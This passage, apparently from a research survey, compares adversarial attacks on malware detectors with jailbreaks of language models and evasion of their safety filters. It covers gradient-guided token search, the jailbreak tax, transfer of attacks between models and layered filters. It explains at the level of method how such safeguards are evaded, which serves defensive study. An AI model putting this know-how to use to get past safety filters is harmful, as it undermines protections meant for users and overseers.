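Few studies make this kind of check. Pierazzi and colleagues report that, of more than 1,600 papers on attacks against machine learning in six years, roughly 40 were about malware, and many of those worked only in the feature space. Park (2020), in *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers*, likewise found that many proposed attacks produce a vector but no runnable file. In 2025 Jafari and Shameli-Sendi still tested only feature-space attacks, because these are easier to control in an experiment and, in their view, relevant in practice.

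The 2025 competition that Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues describe is an exception. The table shows the share of malware that four detectors caught in the competition's vector and app tracks, with at most 100 features changed. DeepTrust, a sequence of neural networks, won the vector track, and its developers ran it on the altered apps outside the contest. C-PCT is a neural network trained on data that arrives in stages.

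| Detector | No attack | Altered vectors | Altered apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 19.9% | 77.7% |
| Sec-SVM | 75.4% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| C-PCT | 59.6% | 0.2% | 35.8% |
| DREBIN | 77.3% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

All four detectors caught more of the altered apps than of the altered vectors. The need to keep an app working may explain part of the difference, but the attacker in the app track also knew less, having no knowledge of the model or its features. The results don't show how much each factor contributed. The detectors' ranking also changed between the two tests, with C-PCT doing worse than Sec-SVM on vectors but three times as well on apps.

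In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) examined whether training on altered vectors protects a detector against altered files. Making one working altered Windows file took them 45 seconds on average, while making an altered vector took 0.002 seconds. If altered vectors were good enough for training, defenders could save most of that time.

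The study used realistic changes to attack three versions of each classifier: one with ordinary training, one also trained on unrealistic examples, and one also trained on realistic examples. For text, the unrealistic examples contained misspellings and the realistic ones contained synonyms. For the network-traffic detector, which looked for signs of a botnet (a group of hijacked computers), the realistic changes obeyed the rules that real traffic has to follow. The table gives the share of realistically altered inputs that each version classified correctly.

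| Task | Ordinary training | Unrealistic examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Botnet traffic (one of three data sets) | 0% | 100% | 100% |

For Windows malware, the unrealistic examples were nearly useless, and quadrupling their number didn't help. Dyrmishi and colleagues also tried vectors that satisfied all the constraints they could specify, such as consistent totals. The detector trained on these caught 75.8% of the altered files, slightly less than with ordinary training. Satisfying some known constraints is therefore not enough to make a vector a good substitute for a real file.

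They explain this by comparing the directions in which the realistic and unrealistic attacks moved an input, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The average was between 0.88 and 0.97 for botnet traffic but 0.39 for malware, where the realistic attack also moved inputs much further. In the botnet data they examined most closely, both attacks relied mainly on the same feature, so training against one also protected against the other.

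Part of the malware result may come from how Dyrmishi and colleagues made one set of unrealistic examples. They built it against a separate neural network because the detector was a random forest, which has no useful derivatives. This can't be the whole explanation, because examples from a search method that needs no derivatives did no better.

Training on the wrong examples may even do harm. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) cites earlier findings that careless adversarial training, in which a model learns from altered examples, can make the model more vulnerable to examples altered in other ways.

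The offensive-tweet classifier is the closest of the four to a safety filter. Training it on unrealistic examples gave some protection, but less than a quarter as much as training it on realistic ones. A spelling checker caught 87% of the successful misspelled examples but only 7% of those with synonyms, so a system that corrected spelling first would have stopped most of the attacks that training on unrealistic examples prepared the classifier for.

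### When the input is a request

People can type any text they like into a chat window, so the gap between vectors and files largely disappears for a filter that reads text. Pierazzi and colleagues list the side-effect features of a text attack as zero. The gap remains for probes, which read the guarded model's activations rather than the text.

For text, the harder requirement is that the altered request must still serve its purpose. An add-only rule can't ensure this, because added words can change the meaning of existing words. Adding "not" to "tell me which of these mushrooms are safe to eat" reverses the request. In a DREBIN vector, by contrast, a permission remains present whatever else the attacker adds. Removing words can also be harmless, as when someone leaves out "please". Whether a change preserves a request depends on the meaning of the whole text, so counting additions and removals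 can't determine it.

An attack on a language model can also succeed only partly. The model may comply with a disguised request but answer it badly, because the disguise has made the task harder to understand or carry out. Malware that loses its malicious behaviour has failed, and a tester can often see this by running it. Judging the quality of a harmful answer takes expert knowledge, and the tester also needs to know how well the model would have answered without its safeguards.

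Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both difficulties by using questions with known answers. They took school and competition mathematics and multiple-choice biology questions, and made models refuse them through instructions or extra training. Then they applied eight known jailbreak methods and marked the answers. They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the model's original accuracy that is lost:

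$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{BaseUtil} - \text{JailUtil}}{\text{BaseUtil}}$$

BaseUtil is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse. JailUtil is its accuracy after the jailbreak, counting only the questions it answered. Leaving out refusals separates answer quality from how often the jailbreak works.

The largest loss was 92% of the model's original accuracy. In one of the worst cases, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters lost 91%, falling from 93.9% of the school mathematics problems solved to about 8%. Other methods reduced accuracy by almost nothing. Simply undoing the instruction or training to refuse left accuracy intact, so the model could still solve the problems and the jailbreak itself caused the loss.

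A method's success rate gave no clear indication of how much accuracy the model would lose. Larger models did not lose less, and losses were not consistently greater on harder mathematics problems. To test a model's own safety training, Nikolić and colleagues also reworded mathematics problems to sound harmful. As a control, they made versions with equally unusual but harmless subjects, such as unicorns, and kept only the problems that the model could solve in that form. On the harmful-sounding versions of these problems, methods that got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the time still reduced its accuracy by up to 26%.

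These tests covered models' refusals, not separate filters. Cunningham and colleagues measured the same kind of loss for two disguises that could get past an earlier generation of Anthropic's filters. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without a disguise, 32.3% under one disguise and 49% under the other. By the formula above, the taxes are 56% and 34%. The lower score is about seven points above the 25% expected from guessing.

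A disguise that damages the model's answers this much gives the defender some protection even when the filter misses it. Defenders can't rely on this, though, because Nikolić and colleagues found methods that do almost no damage. Cunningham and colleagues similarly warned, based on the difference between their two disguises, that attackers could probably find less damaging ones. The same percentage loss may also matter less as models improve, because a strong model that loses a third of its accuracy can still outperform a weak one that loses none.

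Malware detection has no close equivalent of this loss of usefulness. Adding 20 unused permissions to an app doesn't make it work any worse. Language-model testers, however, have to decide how much usefulness an evasion must preserve to count as successful. Cunningham and colleagues counted an answer as harmful only if it met at least half as many of the grading criteria as an answer from an unprotected model.

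### Which texts count as admissible

The add-only rule gives malware researchers an agreed set of permitted changes. Jailbreak researchers have no such agreement, and the inputs they compare range from gibberish to fluent persuasion. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a common limit that admits only text whose wording is sufficiently likely to occur in ordinary writing.

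An n-gram is a run of $n$ tokens, and their model uses pairs. They counted how often each token follows each other token in a collection of about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. If $C$ stands for a count, the estimated probability of token $w_n$ after token $w_{n-1}$ is:

$$P(w_n \mid w_{n-1}) = \frac{C(w_{n-1}, w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})}$$

They add 1 to the count of every pair, so that a pair missing from the collection doesn't get a probability of zero. Perplexity then measures how surprising a stretch of text is. For a window of eight tokens, which contains seven pairs, it is:

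$$\text{PPL} = \left(\prod_{n=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

If every pair has a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity is 100. If one of the seven has a probability of only 1 in a million, perhaps because of an unusual name, the perplexity rises to about 373. Boreiko and colleagues set the limit at 38,276, and 99.9% of natural text falls below it. A prompt is admissible if the perplexity stays below the limit as the window slides along it.

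A large language model could supply the probabilities instead, but the limit would then differ from model to model. Pair counts give the same limit for all models, show a tester which pair made a text inadmissible, and take little computing power to look up. Boreiko and colleagues argue that when a limit takes a lot of computing power to check, a model can look robust merely because testers run out of it before they find a successful attack.

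This set of admissible texts differs from $S(x)$ because it does not depend on an original input. A permitted malware vector has to keep everything in $x$, but an admissible prompt may share no words with the request it replaces. Restricting prompts to this set resembles the plausibility condition that Pierazzi and colleagues set for altered programs, but it does not require a prompt to keep the original request's purpose.

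Boreiko and colleagues found that attacks designed with the limit in mind still worked against models' refusals, though somewhat less often. A stricter limit reduced their success further but also rejected more ordinary text. Even the original limit is too strict for some languages, because the text collection is officially English only. It rejected 0.3% of 300 test requests in English, 29% of the same requests in German and 69% in Finnish. The limit therefore classes most of the Finnish requests as unnatural, and would block them if used as a filter.

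A judge, usually another language model, has to decide whether an admissible prompt got the attacker what they wanted. To check such judges, two of the researchers labelled 2,000 answers without knowing which attack or model had produced them. They counted a jailbreak as successful only if the answer was harmful and relevant to the request. The judge used in the main tests agreed with them on 92% of the answers but missed 18% of the successful jailbreaks. The first version of Llama Guard missed 52% when tested on the same answers.

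## Why searching over tokens differs from flipping feature bits

After testers decide which changes to allow, they need a way to find the ones that work. Derivatives are a good guide for binary feature vectors, where Podschwadt and Takabi found that adding features ranked by derivative was far more effective than adding random ones. Derivatives can also be calculated for text, but the results have been less reliable.

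### Text as a corner of a cube

A vector of three binary features is a corner of a cube. Each feature is one dimension, and its value determines which end of that dimension the corner is at. With $d$ features, the cube has $d$ dimensions and $2^d$ corners, and an attack on a malware detector moves from corner to corner.

Text fits the same picture if each token becomes a one-hot vector. This vector has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token that occupies the position and 0s everywhere else. A text of $n$ tokens from a vocabulary $V$ is then:

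$$x \in \{0,1\}^{n \times |V|} \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_{v \in V} x_{iv} = 1 \text{ for every position } i$$

Suppose the vocabulary is "cat", "dog" and "fish", and a text has two positions. "Cat fish" is encoded as (1, 0, 0) followed by (0, 0, 1). These six bits have 64 possible settings, but only nine represent texts, because each position must hold exactly one token.

Adding a feature to a malware vector changes one entry, while replacing a token in one-hot encoded text changes two, because the old token's entry must become 0 and the new token's entry must become 1. The add-only rule from malware research therefore can't be applied literally to text of a fixed length. An extra 1 would put two tokens in the same position, so the rule would allow no changes. An attacker can add tokens by making the text longer, but the new tokens may change what the old ones mean.

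The derivative-based estimates also have nearly the same form. For a malware vector, the estimated change in the loss $L$ from adding feature $j$ is the derivative $\partial L / \partial x_j$. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, worked out the equivalent for text. If token $b$ replaces token $a$ at position $i$, the estimate is:

$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{ib}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{ia}}$$

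Calculating the exact effect of every possible token replacement would require running the classifier once for each. With ten positions and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, choosing a single replacement would take about a million runs. The gradient estimate ranks all the replacements after one forward and one backward pass through the classifier.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the idea on a classifier that read news articles one character at a time and sorted them into four subjects. Changing at most 10% of the characters made the classifier miscategorise more than 90% of the articles, even counting only mistakes made with at least 90% confidence. Random character changes were much less effective. Derivatives can therefore be a good guide for changing text, at least for a classifier with few categories and a small alphabet.

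Whole words were harder to change. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review changes the review's opinion, so a new classification would be correct. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each new word to be close in meaning to the old one and the same part of speech, and they did not replace the most common function words. Under these rules, they fooled a sentiment classifier on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly. This result is weak evidence about the quality of the derivatives, because the rules allowed so few replacements.

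### Size is not the explanation

There are more texts than feature sets, which might seem enough to explain why text is harder to search. The malware detector that Al-Dujaili and colleagues attacked has 22,761 features. The number of ways to choose ten of them is:

$$\binom{22761}{10} \approx \frac{22761^{10}}{10!} \approx 10^{37}$$

Filling ten positions from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives $100{,}000^{10} = 10^{50}$ possible strings. A computer checking a billion strings every second since the Big Bang would have checked about $4 \times 10^{26}$ of them, a negligible share.

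The gap also closes quickly if the attacker may add a few more features. Choosing 14 instead of ten already gives about $10^{50}$ sets. Grosse and colleagues searched a far larger space, since they could add up to 20 features from an even longer list, and their attack usually succeeded. Success depends on how well the search method separates good changes from bad ones without trying them.

### Order and context

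A set of ten features is the same set in any order, which is why the calculation above divides by $10!$. Ten different tokens can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, and each is a different text. Inserting a token also moves every later token one position, whereas adding a feature to a malware vector leaves all the other entries where they were.

A bigger difference is that a token's effect depends on its context. For example, a classifier might score two-word phrases by counting "good" as 1 and "bad" as −1, doubling that value after "very" and reversing its sign after "not". Replacing "good" with "bad" would then lower the score of "very good" from 2 to −2 but raise the score of "not good" from −1 to 1. An attacker who learned the replacement's effect in one phrase would be misled in the other. In the original DREBIN detector, by contrast, a permission has the same weight in every app.

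Features also interact in a neural network that detects malware, but tokens interact more in a language model. In every layer, a token's representation depends on that token and all the tokens before it, so changing an early token can change how the model represents everything after it. The ranking of possible replacements at the other positions may then be out of date.

Changing even one character can have a large effect. In the news classifier that Ebrahimi and colleagues tested, changing "local" to "loral", which a person would read as a typo, moved the word's internal representation close to those of "moral" and "coral". The five words with the closest representations no longer included "local".

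### How far a derivative reaches

A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that it learned in training. If $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the embeddings of two tokens and $g$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position, the estimate in *HotFlip* is the same as:

$$\Delta L \approx g \cdot (E_b - E_a)$$

This assumes the loss changes linearly between the two embeddings. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which looks for tokens that language models handle abnormally, notes that this approximation is most accurate near its starting point. Earlier methods applied it across the whole vocabulary, including to tokens with very different embeddings. *GlitchMiner* searches among nearby tokens instead.

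Suppose an embedding were a single number, with the current token at 0 and two alternatives at 1 and 5. If a token at $z$ changes the loss by $4z - z^2$, the slope at 0 is 4. A linear estimate from that slope predicts that the token at 1 will raise the loss by 4 and the token at 5 will raise it by 20. In fact, the token at 1 raises it by 3 and the token at 5 lowers it by 5. An attacker using this estimate to raise the loss would choose the wrong token.

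Feature bits have the same problem in principle, because a change from 0 to 1 isn't small either. But the first layer of a malware network adds up contributions from every feature present, often dozens of them. One more feature usually changes that sum only a little, whereas a new token replaces everything at its position. This probably explains part of the difference, but it is inferred from how the models are built, not measured.

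Bit derivatives become less useful when an attack relies on them for many changes at once. Al-Dujaili and colleagues proposed setting every missing feature whose derivative exceeds a cut-off, then recalculating the derivatives. When Podschwadt and Takabi tried this on their two networks, the altered malware evaded detection 5.6% and 11.7% of the time, no more often than unaltered malware. Setting one feature per step did slightly better, at 12.7% and 13.7%.

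Rounding causes trouble in both fields. A search that moves freely through the embedding space ends up between tokens and has to return to a real one. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) compares search methods on the harmless task of finding a description that matches a picture. It explains that small random steps are useless here because the nearest real token is often the one the search started from. A malware feature value of 0.3 rounds back to 0 in the same way. To avoid this, the paper's random search replaces tokens directly and keeps the best single replacement from each batch.

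### Tests with known solutions

When a search of this kind fails, either no successful input exists or the search missed it. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) built a test to distinguish these cases. They ran very large numbers of short token sequences through GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and selected harmless outputs that appeared about once in a million tries. Every test had a solution, because at least one sequence had already produced each output. They then tested whether two published optimisers, ARCA and GBDA, could find sequences that produced these outputs.

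The table shows the share of tests each method solved. In the lower rows, the optimisers could use more tokens than the known solution contains.

| Tokens allowed | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number as the known solution | 100% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 100% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 100% | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 100% | 30.6% | 9.5% |

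Brute force scores 100% because the tests include only outputs that it had already found. Even with ten times as many tokens, the better optimiser missed more than two thirds of the solutions. A tester who had only that optimiser's results would have concluded that most of these outputs were impossible to produce.

Carlini and colleagues also tested models that accept images as well as text. Their gradient-based search succeeded every time when it could adjust pixels by small amounts. These models answer with the same kind of text, so a model's apparent resistance to text attacks may come largely from the difficulty of searching over tokens. The percentages are out of date, since GPT-2 is small by current standards and optimisers have improved since 2023, but the argument that a failed search proves little does not depend on them.

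### Measuring how informative token derivatives are

A more direct check is to compare the ranking that derivatives give with the effect of actually replacing the tokens. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) did this for an interpretability task that involved no attack. The aim was to find short texts that strongly activate a chosen direction inside Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, because such texts help show what the direction represents.

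They went back over earlier searches for 50 of these directions. At each step, they tried 64 replacements drawn from the 1,024 tokens with the best derivatives and noted which ones improved the text. Improvements were almost equally common at every rank, but the few large ones were concentrated near the top.

The derivatives may still be useful even though improvements are spread evenly among the 1,024 top-ranked tokens, because those tokens are a small part of the vocabulary. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, those with better derivatives improved the text more often. But when they drew tokens to which the model gave a high probability, many of the improvements had poor derivatives. The derivatives consistently underestimated punctuation and formatting, which made up most of the worst-ranked tokens.

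The outcome also depended heavily on luck. When Cardoso and colleagues repeated searches from the same starting text, changing only the random choices, the median gap between the best and worst runs was 20% of the strongest activation found in ordinary text. Starting from a model-written sentence gave better results than starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons. A single failed run is therefore weak evidence, and testers need to repeat a search from several starting points.

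Across 486 directions, a search guided by derivatives beat a search without them on 56.4% and lost on the rest. The search without derivatives chose from tokens that the model predicted, so it was a stronger baseline than the random additions in Podschwadt and Takabi's malware tests, which achieved almost nothing. The two searches tended to fail on different directions, and a combination of them beat the derivative-guided search on 70.4%. In text, a language model's own predictions can supply much of the guidance that a malware attacker gets from derivatives.

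A search guided by derivatives also needs a numerical objective. Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in their 2025 position paper, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, that safety for a language model depends on context and can't be written as a formal loss. They report that automated attacks outperformed people on image classifiers, but people still found better attacks on language models.

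This argument applies less to a safety filter than to the model behind it. A filter is a classifier that gives a verdict and often a score, which a tester can try to raise or lower. That makes it more like the news classifier in *HotFlip*, where derivatives worked well, than like GPT-2 in the test by Carlini and colleagues, where the goal was one rare output among thousands. Derivatives may therefore be more informative against filters than the language-model results suggest. The attacker's whole task is still harder than evading the filter, because the same text also has to get a useful answer from the model.

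### Transfer between models

An attacker without access to a model's gradients can prepare an input on another model and hope that it also works on the target. In malware detection, this transfer can work better in one direction than the other, as it did between the PDF detectors Hidost and PDFrate.

Language models show a similar imbalance. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, found that jailbreaks made on a model with stronger safety training transferred better to a model with weaker training than the other way round. They also asked whether a jailbreak made for one request works on other requests to the same model. Similarity in meaning between the requests accounted for less than 5% of the variation in success on each of the four models, and measurements of the models' internal activations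 were more informative.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 open models, which make 380 ordered pairs. To measure how alike two models are, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded, for each prompt, which 100 others the model represented most similarly. If $G$ and $G'$ are the two models' complete sets of these links, the similarity is:

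$$m = \frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}$$

If two models have 50 of their 100 neighbours in common for every prompt, they share 50 of the 150 distinct links per prompt, so $m$ is one third.

Angell and colleagues then tested how well a jailbreak's strength against one model predicted its success against another. For very similar models, the prediction was never poor. For less similar models, it ranged from poor to good, so low similarity does not guarantee safety. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

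A defender can also design a small change to a model that stops attacks from transferring to it. *Snare* (2026) presents a defence that adapts an existing model by adding a small set of trained weights. In all three model families tested, attacks made on the original model stopped working on the adapted one. This result is for one defence, and ordinary retraining may not have the same effect.

These studies all measured whether models refuse, not whether separate filters detect an attack. Their findings on similarity suggest that two filters adapted from the same language model could share weaknesses, but none of the studies tested this.

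### Methods that crossed between the fields

Attacks on malware detectors and text classifiers both descend from attacks on linear spam filters, which Ebrahimi and colleagues trace back to 2004. Methods have also moved directly between the two fields. In *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack*, Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2017) adapted an attack designed for film-review classifiers to malware detectors that read the sequence of system calls a program makes as it runs.

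This kind of detector is closer to a language model than DREBIN is. Its input is a window of 140 calls whose order matters, and each call is represented by a one-hot vector over 314 types, just as a token is over a vocabulary. The text attack replaced words, but replacing a call could break the program, so Rosenberg and colleagues allowed only insertions. An insertion shifts every later call, so they had to consider its effect on the whole window, whereas the original method could consider one word at a time.

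Rosenberg and colleagues chose the insertions using the derivatives of a substitute network trained on the target's verdicts. The attack succeeded 93% to 100% of the time against recurrent detectors, which process calls in order. Against a plain feed-forward network it succeeded 95.7% of the time, compared with 50.3% for random changes to the calls. The rate was about 70% against two linear detectors and one made of boosted decision trees, which Rosenberg and colleagues attribute to a greater difference between these detectors and the substitute. The attack also kept checking the target's verdict and changing the sequence until it passed, so these rates are higher than transfer alone would give.

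The high success rates suggest that order alone doesn't make derivatives useless. But this search was easier than the one Carlini and colleagues set for GPT-2, because the detectors had only two possible outputs and a vocabulary of 314 calls, and the attacker could keep inserting calls.

Rosenberg and colleagues developed their adapted search method for malware sequences, but they also tested it on film reviews, the task of the original attack. Both methods fooled the review classifier every time, but the new one added an average of 11.25 words per review, compared with 51.25 for the original. However, film reviews contain no requests, so the altered text did not have to obtain anything useful from a language model.

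No published study appears to have tested the same search method or the same defence on both a malware detector and a language-model safety filter. Dyrmishi and colleagues come close for defences, because they tested both malware and offensive tweets, but they used different attacks for each. Their results also give a reason for caution about applying an explanation from one domain to another. For botnet traffic, realistic and unrealistic attacks had similar directions, which helped to explain why training on unrealistic examples gave complete protection. The directions were just as similar for film reviews and tweets, averaging 0.89 and 0.92 on a scale where 1 means identical, yet the protection was only partial. They found that the misspelled examples were bunched together and those with synonyms were more widely spread, so training on misspellings left out much of the region that synonyms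 can reach.

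## Ensembles of detectors and of safety filters

An ensemble is a group of classifiers with a rule for combining their outputs into one verdict. Ensembles appeal to defenders because an input that evades one classifier may not evade another. The combining rule works the same way whether the classifiers take feature vectors or text as input, so ensembles are an obvious candidate for a defence that carries over from malware detection to safety filters.

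### Why a vote helps only when errors differ

Under majority voting, an ensemble flags an input if more than half of its members flag it. Suppose three detectors each miss 10% of malware and their errors are independent, so a miss by one detector doesn't make a miss by another any more likely. The vote misses a file if exactly two detectors miss it or if all three do:

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028$$

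If three detectors each miss 10% of the malware and their errors are independent, a majority vote misses 2.8%. If all three miss the same files, the vote misses 10%, and two of the detectors add nothing. Voting can also do worse than a single detector. If every missed file fools exactly two of the three, each detector still misses 10%, but the vote misses 15%.

Voting reduces false alarms in the same way. If each detector flags 1% of harmless files and the errors are independent, the vote flags 0.03%. With the same three detectors, a veto rule, which flags an input if any member does, misses 0.1% of the malware but flags almost 3% of harmless files.

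Operators who stack several safety filters usually apply a veto rule, since any filter can block a prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact share of harmful inputs that get past two filters:

$$P = m_1 m_2 + r\,s_1 s_2, \quad \text{where } s_i = \sqrt{m_i(1-m_i)}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the filters' miss rates, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of their misses, and $r$ is the correlation between the misses. If each filter misses 10%, the pair misses 1% when $r$ is 0, 5.5% when it is 0.5 and 10% when it is 1.

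These sums treat the inputs as given, but an attacker chooses the input. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states that if more than half of the members classify an input correctly however an attacker alters it within the permitted limits, the majority vote does too. To beat a majority vote of three detectors, an attacker therefore needs a single input that fools two of them.

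Suppose three linear detectors flag any score above 0, and a malicious vector scores 1 on each. Adding feature A lowers the first detector's score by 2 and doesn't affect the others. Adding feature B does the same to the second detector. Neither feature alone changes the majority verdict, but a vector with both gets past the vote. The first two detectors have different weaknesses, but the attacker can exploit both in one vector, so their errors coincide. The vote raises the number of changes needed from one to two, which would stop an attacker limited to one change but not one who can make 20.

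### Two malware results that disagree

Stokes and colleagues trained ensembles of three and five neural networks on their Windows data and combined their predictions by majority vote. They compared the ensembles with single networks that used distillation, weight decay or no defence. After 20 feature changes, far fewer altered vectors evaded the ensembles than evaded any of the single networks, and the ensemble of five did better than the ensemble of three. Accuracy on unaltered files hardly changed, but training and running several networks took more computing power.

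Podschwadt and Takabi found almost no benefit from an ensemble of three networks. They tried to make the networks differ by varying their layers. The first had two layers of 1,000 units, the second had eight layers of 64, and the third had two layers of 256 and 128. They also used dropout, which switched off half of the units at random during training, to make the networks differ more. The table shows the share of malware classified as benign in some of their tests, including malware that was already missed before it was altered.

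| Attack | One undefended network | Ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 8.7% |
| Random additions | 11.7% | 15.7% |
| Additions ranked by derivative | 100% | 100% |
| Removals ranked by derivative | 100% | 100% |
| Repeated gradient sign steps, then rounding | 100% | 100% |
| Adding all features above a derivative cut-off | 11.7% | 100% |
| MalGAN | 77.1% | 12.5% |

Eight of the twelve attacks succeeded every time against the ensemble. One of these, which adds every feature whose derivative exceeds a cut-off, had never succeeded against the single network. The ensemble caught somewhat more unaltered malware than the single network did. It also did much better against MalGAN, an attack that learns from a copy of the detector, perhaps because a copy matches three different networks less closely than it matches one.

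The amount of data may explain part of the disagreement. Podschwadt and Takabi's figures for defences match their small permissions collection of 398 apps, about 224 of them for training. With so few examples, networks of any shape may rely on the same few permissions. Stokes and colleagues had about 1.5 million training files, which gave their networks more opportunity to learn different signs of malware. Small differences also mean little with only about 50 malicious test apps, since the increase from 11.7% to 15.7% under random additions amounts to two apps.

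The single network in the smaller study was also very weak. If each member of the ensemble could be fooled every time, voting could not help much. In the Windows tests, deeper single networks resisted some of the altered vectors even without a defence.

The attackers could change very different shares of the features. Twenty changes are 0.04% of the 50,000 features that Stokes and colleagues used, while 25 changes are 7.6% of the 330 permissions. Adding permissions in ranked order evaded the single permissions network after about 14 changes on average, so the limit of 25 left the attacker about 11 more to use against the ensemble. A defence that doubles the number of changes needed could look strong in the Windows test and useless in the permissions test.

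The remaining question is whether each attack targeted the whole ensemble. A majority verdict, like a random forest's score, has no useful derivative, so an attacker has to combine the members' derivatives some other way, such as by averaging them. Stokes and colleagues assumed the attacker had every member's parameters and thresholds but did not explain how the attack combined the derivatives. If the attack used only one member's derivatives, its low success rate would mainly show that attacks on one network transfer poorly to others.

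Podschwadt and Takabi did not explain how they combined the networks' outputs either, but this matters less for their result, because an attack that succeeds every time proves that evasion is possible. Their test shows that combining three different network designs can fail to provide any protection. The Windows result is more relevant to large detectors, but it supports only the narrower conclusion that an ensemble made one kind of attack less successful within 20 changes.

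### Strengthening the members first

In *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*, Li and Li (2020) avoided the missing derivative by combining the networks' scores in a weighted sum, which an attacker can differentiate to target the whole ensemble. Li and Li compared a single adversarially trained network with two adversarially trained ensembles. In one ensemble, they exposed each member to a different attack to make the members more diverse.

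The experiments used 10,000 features from each of two Android collections, DREBIN and a set of apps from late 2017 in the AndroZoo archive. One attack ran four gradient-based searches and kept the vector with the highest loss. A repeated version did this up to five times, each time starting from the previous result. For each detector, the table gives the share of 800 malicious apps it caught and its false positive rate on the full test set.

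| Test | Single network | Ensemble | Diversified ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, one round | 71.1% | 71.0% | 79.6% |
| DREBIN, repeated | 65.1% | 38.3% | 52.8% |
| DREBIN, false positives | 3.7% | 5.0% | 3.7% |
| AndroZoo, one round | 42.3% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| AndroZoo, repeated | 29.8% | 59.6% | 72.8% |
| AndroZoo, false positives | 2.1% | 4.3% | 3.7% |

After one round of the attack on DREBIN, the ensembles did at least as well as the single network. Repeating the attack barely lowered the single network's detection rate but nearly halved the plain ensemble's. On the AndroZoo apps, both ensembles still detected much more malware than the single network under the repeated attack. Adding a fifth search, which makes vectors resemble those of harmless apps, strengthened the attack and narrowed the gap. The single network then caught 19.1% of the AndroZoo malware, and the ensembles caught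 36.5% and 30.1%. The ensembles also flagged about twice as many harmless apps as the single network, so part of their advantage may come from flagging more apps overall.

Li and Li conclude that ensembles help when their members are already robust. They prove that if the members' errors are not negatively correlated, the mean squared error of an ensemble of $l$ networks is at least $1/l$ of the best member's error. This bound limits how much an ensemble can help but doesn't guarantee that it will, and the error can be arbitrarily large if the members cannot resist the attack. Their experiments fit the conclusion only loosely, because the ensembles helped on the data where the single hardened network was weaker.

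All these networks learned from the same data. Commercial scanners come from different companies, so their errors might overlap less. Li and Li submitted the 800 altered apps to VirusTotal, a service that runs more than 70 scanners. Most of the altered apps drew fewer than 25 detections, compared with only about 1% of the originals. This suggests that the scanners share some weaknesses, although none of the apps escaped every scanner. Some of the missing detections may not have been errors, because the changes may have broken the apps. Li and Li checked eight altered apps whose originals worked, and only three still ran.

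Rashid and Such (2022), in *StratDef*, propose replacing the vote with a random choice of one detector from a pool for each file, favouring those that did well against simulated attacks. An attacker then doesn't know which detector will classify the file. They tested this on DREBIN and on a Windows collection with 22,761 features, using attackers who knew the training data but not the detectors in the pool.

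Against the strongest of these attackers, StratDef caught up to 52.6% of the altered DREBIN malware, while a majority vote of the same detectors caught at most 30%. On the Windows data, StratDef caught up to 100% and the vote caught more than 90%. Rashid and Such attribute the difference between the datasets to the attacker being able to both add and remove features in DREBIN but only add them in the Windows data. A veto rule wrongly flagged up to 25% of the harmless DREBIN apps.

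Much of StratDef's advantage seems to come from choosing good detectors. Single detectors with heavy adversarial training also caught more than 50% on DREBIN and more than 90% on the Windows data. The versions of StratDef that used game theory to set the probabilities used at most 30% of their pool against the strongest attacker and favoured adversarially trained models. These results come from attacks on substitute models. An attacker who can resubmit a file gets another random draw each time, so a file that fools only some of the detectors may eventually pass.

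### Whether safety filters make the same errors

Combining different models modestly improves language-model filters' scores on ordinary detection tests. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) describes small classifiers that read the internal representations of open language models. The best single classifier had an average F1 score of 86.7%, and the best combination reached 87.7%. A high F1 score means that a classifier catches most harmful text and raises few false alarms. Combinations that mixed Qwen and Llama models tended to beat pairs from one family, which is the expected result of voting if models from different families make less similar errors. These scores don't measure how well a combination resists deliberate evasion.

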